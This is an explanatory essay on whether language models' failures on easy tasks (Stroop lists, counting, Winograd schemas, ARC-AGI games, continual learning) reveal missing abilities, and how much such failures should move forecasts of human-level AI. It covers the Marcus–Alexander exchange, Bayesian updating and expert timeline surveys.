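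Dentella and colleagues had also faulted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for misjudging whether seven difficult sentences were grammatical. When Rakshit and colleagues asked people about the same sentences, the average rating contradicted the official answer on six of the seven. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks in general. However, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* found that people's judgments on its sentences were largely accurate and stable, while those of three early models were barely better than chance and kept changing.

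### The Stroop test

A model's failure on the Stroop test is harder to excuse by pointing out that people make mistakes too. People slow down when a color word is printed in a different color, but they rarely name the wrong color. The best-known study of language models on this task is *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and executive control is the ability to keep a goal in mind and suppress an automatic response that conflicts with it.

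*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of lists of one to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name the colors the words appeared in. Some lists had color words that all appeared in the color they named, some had none that did, and some had a mix. Control lists had neutral office words or rows of X's instead of color words.

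*AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports that when none of the colors matched the words, GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at 40 words, probably for the mixed lists. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 produced similar results.

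The controls make this a strong experiment. The models named the colors of the X's almost perfectly, so they could distinguish the colors, and they also read the words almost perfectly, so they hadn't lost their place in the picture. The conflict between word and color caused the errors, and in long lists the models went back to reading the words. Identifying the test didn't help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once received a ten-word list without instructions, identified it as a Stroop test, and still got three of the ten colors wrong.

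Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack a mechanism for executive control. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they suggest that adding one is crucial for AGI. Yet Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, and he has seen models solve the task perfectly when they run code. He thinks running code only avoids the test, as a person would by blurring their vision so they can't read the words.

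He is right if the purpose is to measure how well a system suppresses reading. The problem is premise 4, which says the ability is necessary for general intelligence. Ability A has to be the same in premises 2 and 4, but the Stroop argument is persuasive only if A changes its meaning between them. If A is "naming 40 clashing colors without help", anything with A would pass, but general intelligence doesn't require it, since color-blind people are generally intelligent and can't do it. If A is "sticking to a goal despite distractions", which a person does even by squinting to avoid reading the words, general intelligence plausibly does require it, but a system could have that ability and still fail this test.

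A general lack of executive control should also show up in other tests of distraction, but the results are mixed. In the flanker task, the solver responds to the middle symbol in a row and ignores its neighbors. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used letters that stood for different keys and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to about 40–60%, far below people's, when the neighbors stood for a different key from the middle letter. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models with arrows instead. Conflicting neighbors raised the models' error rate by about 13 percentage points and people's by six, but that difference could be due to chance. *Measuring Cognitive Control* (Luo, 2025) found that conflict lowered the accuracy of models that process pictures, although some were nearly perfect on the standard tasks. If a single missing mechanism were responsible,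 the size of the problem probably wouldn't depend so much on the model and the symbols.

### Errors unlike human ones

The best sceptical arguments don't depend on any one test. Sceptics who make these arguments accept that people make mistakes too, but claim that language models make mistakes of a different kind.

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are poor at abstraction, meaning that they learn to handle cases that resemble their training examples but don't reliably learn rules that apply to every case. Models' failure to follow the Tower of Hanoi procedure up to ten disks fits this argument well, because the rule is the same for any number of disks. But people fail at the longer versions too. Marcus replies that AGI should do better than an unaided person, and in doing so he gives up the claim that the failure shows models lack an ability people have.

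Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that the models learn from the wrong material. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." LeCun wants systems with a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that they can use to predict the effects of an action. Read literally, the 2022 claim no longer applies to the leading models, because they also learn from pictures and from the results of their own attempts at tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs that predicted where patrols would move, which is a kind of world model. But the games are small and perfectly predictable, so they don't show whether a model can do this in a real setting such as a kitchen.

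In *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. A model may answer a question in one wording and fail it in another that people would consider equivalent, and it often shows no sense of when to be unsure. She concludes that whatever world models these systems may have are not like ours. Her main example of an irrelevant detail is the kiwi problem, where the evidence has weakened since Apple's study, but her broader point has better support.

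Hou and colleagues tested that point by comparing the models with human data on 13 psychological tasks. The models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors. In a version of the Stroop test that used written color labels instead of colored ink, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% when word and color clashed, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The gap appeared in all 23 model families. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. They correctly repeated three digits backward 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so neither result measures their memory, but no ordinary person is better at repeating nine digits in order than three digits backward.

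The models were also bad at reporting when they were wrong. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. People scored 71% and the models 57%. When the models could place a high or low wager on each answer, 37 of the 54 always chose the same wager.

The reasons models give can be equally unhelpful. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks asked the car wash question with reasoning switched off, and four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word. This looks like a stock reply, so the reasons in it are weaker evidence that the models considered the question than a person's reasons would be.

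These differences are good evidence that the models work differently from people, but they don't show that an ability is missing, because a system that works differently will run into different obstacles. For example, the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did, so the models had this information but failed to report it. Hou and colleagues also had 51 of the 54 models answer directly, without written reasoning. In a task of judging whether a letter matches the one two places back, only the three reasoning models were better than people at telling real matches from near misses. All three were small, with 14 billion parameters (learned values) or fewer.

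Mitchell argued in August 2026 that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* She doesn't claim that the present tests settle what models can do. Her website also lists a forthcoming paper on distinguishing performance from competence in tests of abstract reasoning. She asks for the same controls as Firestone, but worries more about tests that overstate the models' abilities.

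### Success can mislead too

Optimists often make the reverse argument that a model has ability A because it passes a hard task that only something with A could pass. This argument needs its own version of premise 2, which can just as easily be false.

*Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that was very good at recognizing malignant skin lesions in photographs. But it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. The essay also notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had been trained on many of the earlier problems.

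*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes an experiment in which test scores understated one model's ability and possibly overstated another's. The researchers compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on tests of understanding what others think. One test was about faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. GPT-4 struggled with these, and LLaMA2 did better than people. Follow-up tests showed that GPT-4 could draw the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it, while LLaMA2 may have just tended to say that people didn't know things. That tendency gives the right answer whenever the speaker is ignorant, much as always saying "drive" passes the car wash test.

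Claude could not have memorized the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with it, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. It shows that Claude could do mathematics of that difficulty with a mathematician guiding the approach. A single success that rules out shortcuts is stronger evidence than a single failure, because it proves that the system can do the task under those conditions, whereas a failure leaves several explanations open.

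A model's performance in mathematics is evidence only about mathematics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people go wrong when they infer a machine's general competence from one performance, as Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* explains. If a person can do something intellectually demanding, we can safely assume that they can do many other things, but we have no basis for assuming this of a machine. Brooks is addressing people impressed by ChatGPT, but his argument applies equally to people who see a model miscount mugs and conclude that it can't reason. They too assume that abilities go together in a machine the way they do in people.

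### Missing or unused?

The easiest way to find out whether an ability is missing is to change the conditions. GPT-5.4 never counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly with reasoning off and always did with it on, so its consistent failure didn't show that it was unable to count them. This test works only if the change doesn't supply the solution. The Duke harness was built around the ARC-AGI-3 game that it helped to solve, so some of the ability shown was its designers'. A paired question with a different right answer, like the one about buying a gift card at the car wash, helps rule out instructions that only push the model toward one reply. If no instruction helps, that is weaker evidence than a success would be, because researchers may not have found the right instruction.

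Retraining gives more ambiguous evidence. Firestone describes image networks that classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they relied on texture and ignored shape. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, the networks began to use shape. Firestone concludes that they had been able to use shape all along and hadn't needed to. But the experiment shows only that this type of network can learn to use shape, because training on an entire new set of pictures could just as well have created the ability. If a few dozen examples had produced the same change, that would be much better evidence that the ability was already there.

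If training gives a model a general ability, or uncovers one it already had, the model should also do better on related problems it hasn't practiced. The Llama model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on the Alice puzzle didn't, so the training had taught it something narrower than the relation between brothers and sisters.

Researchers can train a simple program to read a fact, such as the number of mugs in a picture, from a network's internal values. If the program succeeds on new pictures, those values contain the number even when the network's answer is wrong. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter the values and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If researchers can't recover the number at any stage of the network's processing, rewording the question is unlikely to help.

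Miscounting mugs is more likely to reflect a missing ability than miscounting letters, because Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors.

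## Does a missing ability say when human-level AI will arrive?

Suppose models miscount mugs because they really do lack an ability. A forecaster still needs several more steps to get from that gap to a date:

1. Current models lack ability A, which human-level AI requires.
2. More scale and more training of the present kind will not supply A.
3. So A requires a new idea.
4. New ideas take a long time.
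5. So human-level AI is far off.

Scale means larger networks, more training data and more computing power. The claim that scale won't supply the missing ability is a prediction, and so is the claim that new ideas will take a long time. People have made similar predictions about language models since at least 2020, so there is a record to compare these with.

### Alexander and Marcus

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had failed. One prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported 157 tests of GPT-3, its successor, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one test, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape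 juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave 15 of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He argued that critics kept naming tasks that they said required true intelligence, and that a larger model would do them a year or two later. He added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because someone could also fix a particular complaint about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, without making it intelligent.

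Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that developers had fixed some of the examples but none of the general problems, such as reasoning about physical objects and social situations. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. Both men therefore expected new errors to replace the old ones, but they disagreed about whether this would ever stop.

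Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 of their examples on the newer version. It succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, but some answers had become worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven and the 2022 version answered five. Alexander couldn't have noticed answers that had become worse because he retested only failures. Retesting only failures can also make a model look better when it hasn't changed. A model that always has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly will get about half of its failed prompts right on a retest.

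The larger set wasn't a representative sample either, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged. They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well. The 45% therefore can't show how often GPT-3 made such mistakes in general. But GPT-3 passed almost half of the tests even though a game running on much the same model had failed them, which suggests that a single failure proves little.

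*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained it on them. Another pointed out that the blog posts about these prompts contained only GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied the posts would have repeated the mistakes. GPT-4 did equally well on a couple of reworded prompts, but that is too few to settle whether it had been trained on the originals. It also made new errors right away, such as misidentifying the third word of a sentence, an error that one commenter admitted missing.

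Alexander was right about the listed examples, and Marcus was right that new ones would be easy to find. Neither result measures how often models fail. A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested a better test. If a class of problems will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models do badly on year after year. SimpleBench looked like such a benchmark in 2024, but within two years the best models matched the scores of its small human sample.

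### Winograd schemas

The same problem had already come up with an older test. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell which is meant, because the grammar is the same in both sentences. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this in 2011 as a test of machine intelligence. He named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had written an early example. By 2019 several language models could answer more than 90% of them correctly, after developers had trained the models further on similar sentences.

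Davis, who had helped to develop the Winograd schema test, wrote in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) that he was confident GPT-3 would do well on it. At the time, he was collecting GPT-3's failures on other questions. Marcus recounts that Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and that it answered this would take nine months because a new cow had to be born.

The models had therefore passed the test without acquiring the common sense that its designers thought it required. A forecaster who expected the schemas to remain unsolved until researchers had a theory of common sense would have been wrong about the date. It would also have been wrong to take the 90% scores as proof of common sense, as the mistake about the cow shows.

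### How long simple failures have lasted

In the table, "largely overcome" means that the best models or systems do well in published tests, even if others still fail.

| Failure | Reported | Largely overcome | What helped | What remained when last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | Scale, and training on similar sentences | – |
| First ARC-AGI grid puzzles | 2019 | 2024 | Reasoning training, with a lot of computing | – |
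| Marcus's everyday prompts | 2020 | 2023 | Scale and further training, perhaps leaked prompts | Rare errors on new easy questions |
| Counting letters | 2024 | 2024–26 | Reasoning training | Errors with reasoning off |
| Alice's brother | 2024 | Partly, by 2025 | Reasoning training | Some errors; newest models untested |
| Famous puzzles made trivial | 2025 | Partly, by 2026 | Newer models | Errors with reasoning off |
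| Long Tower of Hanoi puzzles | 2025 | 2025 | Running code, or a harness that splits up the puzzle | Errors in long chains without tools |
| Walking to the car wash | February 2026 | Some models passed at once | Unclear, perhaps leaked answers later | Assuming conditions that don't apply |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | March 2026 | September 2026 | Stronger models, and a harness that kept their reasoning | – |
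| Long Stroop lists | 2026 | Only with code | Running code | Errors without code |
| Counting objects in pictures | By 2025 | No | – | Errors, though rare in the best models |

Scale accounted for much of the improvement in the Winograd and Marcus rows. In most of the later rows, developers had added something else, such as reasoning training, the ability to run code or a better harness. People who said in 2020 that larger networks alone wouldn't be enough were therefore right about several of these failures. But most of the additions arrived within a few years, and some within months.

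The failures also seem to be getting shorter, from eight years for the Winograd schemas to six months for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The table exaggerates this trend, because a failure first reported in 2026 can appear only as solved in under a year or as still unsolved. Models may yet go on miscounting objects for as long as they failed the Winograd schemas.

### Why critics never run out of examples

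People share an easy question because a model has failed it, and they stop sharing it once models get it right. At any time, then, most of the famous failures are ones that current models still make, however good those models are. Suppose there are 100,000 easy questions that people might ask, and an older model gets 20,000 of them wrong (20%) while a newer one gets 100 wrong (0.1%). A critic can find ten embarrassing examples for either model. The newer model's ten may look just as silly, although it is wrong 200 times less often.

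The opposite mistake is to assume that a model has gained a general ability because it now solves a well-known example. Training on a famous example can teach a model to solve that example and little else. The small Llama model learned to solve the Alice puzzle but not a closely related one, so a test that used only the original puzzle would have wrongly suggested that the problem was fixed.

New questions guard against both mistakes if whoever chooses them doesn't look at how the models do. Few benchmarks meet that condition. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't, so even the best models' high scores on it probably understate how well they do on easy questions in general.

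### How far one failure should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let "short" mean that human-level AI arrives within ten years, "long" that it takes more than ten, and F the failure. Then

P(short | F) = P(short) × P(F | short) / [P(short) × P(F | short) + P(long) × P(F | long)].

All the probabilities in the following examples are invented. A forecaster who gives short and long timelines even odds sees a leading model get some easy question wrong. With so many people looking for mistakes, this was almost bound to happen either way. Say it was 95% likely if timelines are short and 99% likely if they are long. The probability of short timelines becomes

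0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%.

Ten such failures would lower it to 40% if they were independent, but the same models produce them and the same people look for them. The tenth viral mistake should therefore barely change the estimate of anyone who has seen the other nine.

Now suppose that developers have tried to fix one particular failure through three generations of models, and it is still there. This is more surprising if human-level AI is close. If it is 10% likely under short timelines and 40% likely under long ones, the probability of short timelines becomes

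0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 20%.

The stubborn failure moves the forecast by 30 percentage points and the viral one by only one point, even though the viral one may look much sillier. This is because the calculation depends only on how much more likely the failure is under long timelines than under short ones. A failure that nobody has tried to fix is weak evidence, like the viral one, even if it has existed for years.

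A persistent failure can also end suddenly. Language models had made little progress on the first ARC-AGI puzzles by the summer of 2024, so a forecaster at that time might well have lowered their probability of short timelines to 20%. That December, o3 solved most of the puzzles. If such a sudden success was 30% likely under short timelines and 10% likely under long ones, the forecaster should have raised that probability back up to 43%.

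### When a new idea is needed

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander's forecasts implied 60%. Marcus gave an 80% chance that the shift would involve symbol manipulation, in which a program works with explicit statements and rules. Alexander's figure was 34%. Marcus also objected that he had never claimed to have proved anything. He regarded the failures of large models as evidence that researchers should try other approaches.

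Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if developers stopped just enlarging models and instead made the language model one part of a larger system that could store explicit statements in memory and read them back. Much of that had become ordinary practice by 2026. Agents keep notes in files, write programs and check the results. ARC Prize describes the notes GPT-6 Astra kept during its games as a "compact code-like symbolic model". Marcus can fairly claim some credit for this, although he had expected developers to combine language models with traditional symbolic tools, whereas Astra made up its own symbols as it played.

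If these changes count as a paradigm shift, AI did need a new idea, and that idea took about four years to arrive. If they don't, it is hard to say what the missing idea is needed for, since systems without it have overcome most of the failures that Marcus cited in 2020 and 2022. Either way, the argument is much weaker because it relies on the claim that new ideas take a long time.

Reasoning training is the best-documented case. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that even simple ideas take a while. Training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds obvious in hindsight, he wrote, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. The time between the releases of GPT-4 and o1-preview was closer to a year and a half. A delay of that length would add very little to a forecast measured in decades.

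However, ideas that arrived quickly are a biased sample, because nobody can yet date the ones that researchers have failed to find. Experts also have a mixed record of predicting how long such advances will take. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd notes that by September 2026, AI seemed to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that Alpöge had found with Claude. Todd chose this forecast because it missed by so much, so it doesn't show the size of a typical error. But it does show that a community of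 experts can be wrong by almost three decades about what current methods will achieve.

Being confident that AI needs a new idea isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. If we combine Marcus's 90% with an invented 30% chance that the idea takes more than ten years to find and apply, there is a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3) of waiting more than ten years for that reason. If the chance of a long search is 70% instead, the result is 63%. The forecast depends mainly on how long the search will take, and a model's mistakes on easy questions are very weak evidence about that. The only date Marcus mentioned in the exchange was 2029, from a bet he had offered Elon Musk that AGI would not arrive by then.

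### Learning on the job

The strongest candidate for a lasting gap is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience without losing what one already knows. Developers can train a finished model further on new material, but this may overwrite what it learned before. Researchers described this problem in 1989 (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026), so it is far older than any other failure discussed here.

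In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave this gap as his main reason for doubting that AGI was close. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved. He couldn't teach a model that way because he could only rewrite its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which could never be good enough for that student to play well at once.

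Patel conceded that models learn within a session. After he had rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, it would start to suggest better ones, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for the change.

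Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a broader case on the same podcast that October, in an interview with AGI "still a decade away" in its title. Willison (2025) quotes his standard for an agent, which is an employee or intern you would hire. Agents of the time fell short in several ways, including not remembering what people told them. Karpathy considered the problems difficult but tractable. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, said on the show that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode list.

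The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with part of Patel's argument in a reply under the essay. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but he thought these were differences of degree and that both were shrinking. He also thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning held models back on most useful tasks, because on software projects they couldn't yet match a person with three hours to spend, which is too little time to learn a job.

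Patel put the choice more starkly in December 2025. AI companies were spending heavily to train particular skills into models, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they wouldn't, "which means AGI is not imminent" (*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 2025). A third possibility is that companies may find it worthwhile to teach a model most jobs in advance, even if it learns each one inefficiently, because every copy of the model can then use those skills. Such a model could meet a definition of AGI based on paid work and still fail Chollet's, which is about efficient learning. It would do worst in jobs where most of what matters is specific to one employer.

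Researchers began to measure the gap in earnest in 2026. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave models sequences of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and scores higher the fewer searches it makes. Partway through, some of the tables change, so part of what it has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

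gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience, so a system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55, where the maximum is 1, gains 25%. The best result was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view. Software designed to manage a model's memory generally did no better. One such system, which kept a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost twice as much to run. Models often failed to correct early wrong conclusions despite feedback. The percentages are low partly because of how gain is measured, since even a perfect learner needs some experience before it can benefit from it. But a gain of 25% shows that a model with fixed weights can learn from experience kept as text.

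*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in one professional role, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, investigates a bug, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. With one chance to revise each assignment after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments and all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

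| Assignment | Share of all tasks in which Opus 5 passed it | Share of those it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | 86% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 66% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 69% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 85% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 70% |

The middle column falls mainly because one failure ends the task, so it doesn't show that the system gets steadily worse. Counting only the assignments it reached, Opus 5 did about as well on the last as on the second, although the tasks it failed early, probably the harder ones, had dropped out by then. The marking was also strict, because an assignment has about 27 requirements on average and missing one means failing it. The exam therefore measures the ability to do demanding work without mistakes as much as the ability to learn. Its creators acknowledge that to isolate learning, they would need to compare the system with ones whose memory they wipe before each task.

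Neither benchmark's main results include a comparison with people, and neither covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Results from the spring and summer become outdated quickly. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also reward learning from experience, the best models went from under 1% to nearly full marks between May and September. But a model plays each game in one continuous run and keeps its reasoning throughout, whereas an employee builds up knowledge over months.

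Researchers also disagree about whether closing the gap requires a new idea. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He also says that the overwriting of old knowledge is "totally curable" with a method he has worked on. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Others are trying to get the same result with notes and memory files. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether agents learn from earlier tasks. Researchers are now working on the problem directly, so if the gap survives the next few generations of models, it will start to count as the kind of stubborn failure that should change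 a forecast substantially.

Patel accepted almost every step of the argument from a missing ability. He thought that models lacked the ability, that it was essential for replacing workers and that there was no obvious way to add it. Still, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. On Dwarkesh Podcast that December, he expected a first version within a year and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after that. Someone else who replied to his June essay gave even odds by the end of 2028, because they expected AI to be speeding up the research by then. The two agreed about what was missing, but their dates differed because they disagreed about how fast research would go.

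## Forecasts of human-level AI and what they rest on

In late 2026, forecasts of human-level AI ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century. The later dates come mostly from surveys of experts. The earlier ones come from extrapolating measurements such as the length of the tasks AI can complete or how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements include almost no easy puzzles.

### The main forecasts

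The LEAP panel made its most recent forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists under LEAP's definition, which is based on professional work. They also estimated when this would happen if it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

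The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI happening at all, which experts consider 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so around 2057. This estimate is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, published much earlier dates on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

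The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. But unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. These forecasts are out of date because they predate reasoning models. In the next survey, in December 2024, researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem.

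| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task | 2047 (median) | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 (median) | Same |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, defined by professional work | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047 (median) | Same |
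| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |

### How much depends on the definition

The two dates from 2023 show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps the researchers asked about tasks pictured single chores, while those asked about occupations pictured whole careers.

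AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both wordings and recommends quoting a range instead of a median. The combined range runs from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. It summarizes what the researchers believed more fairly than either median alone, but it's too wide to be much use for planning.

Definitions explain less of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone than AGI, so it should come earlier. But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, AI that can do all white-collar work, is close to LEAP's and sets a higher standard of performance, because the AI has to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. LEAP adds requirements that could delay the date, since the system must be on sale within a cost limit and most of the panel must agree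 that it qualifies. These requirements might add a few years, particularly if companies keep their best models to themselves, but they would hardly add twenty.

Forecasters who use the same definition can also disagree widely about dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives its three authors' forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they could. Eli Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. They work together and built their forecasts with the same model, so most of that 40-year difference must come from their judgment about how progress will continue.

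One such judgment is whether present methods lack something essential. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view helps explain why many researchers give late dates. Like Marcus's 90% chance of a paradigm shift, however, it does not show how long finding a new idea will take.

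Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind shows that a missing ability may tell us little about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2025 he put the even-odds date at 2032, largely because models couldn't learn on the job. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz lists him among the people reconsidering their timelines after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

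### Time horizons

Until that evidence appeared, the most influential measurement behind the early dates was the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

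P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

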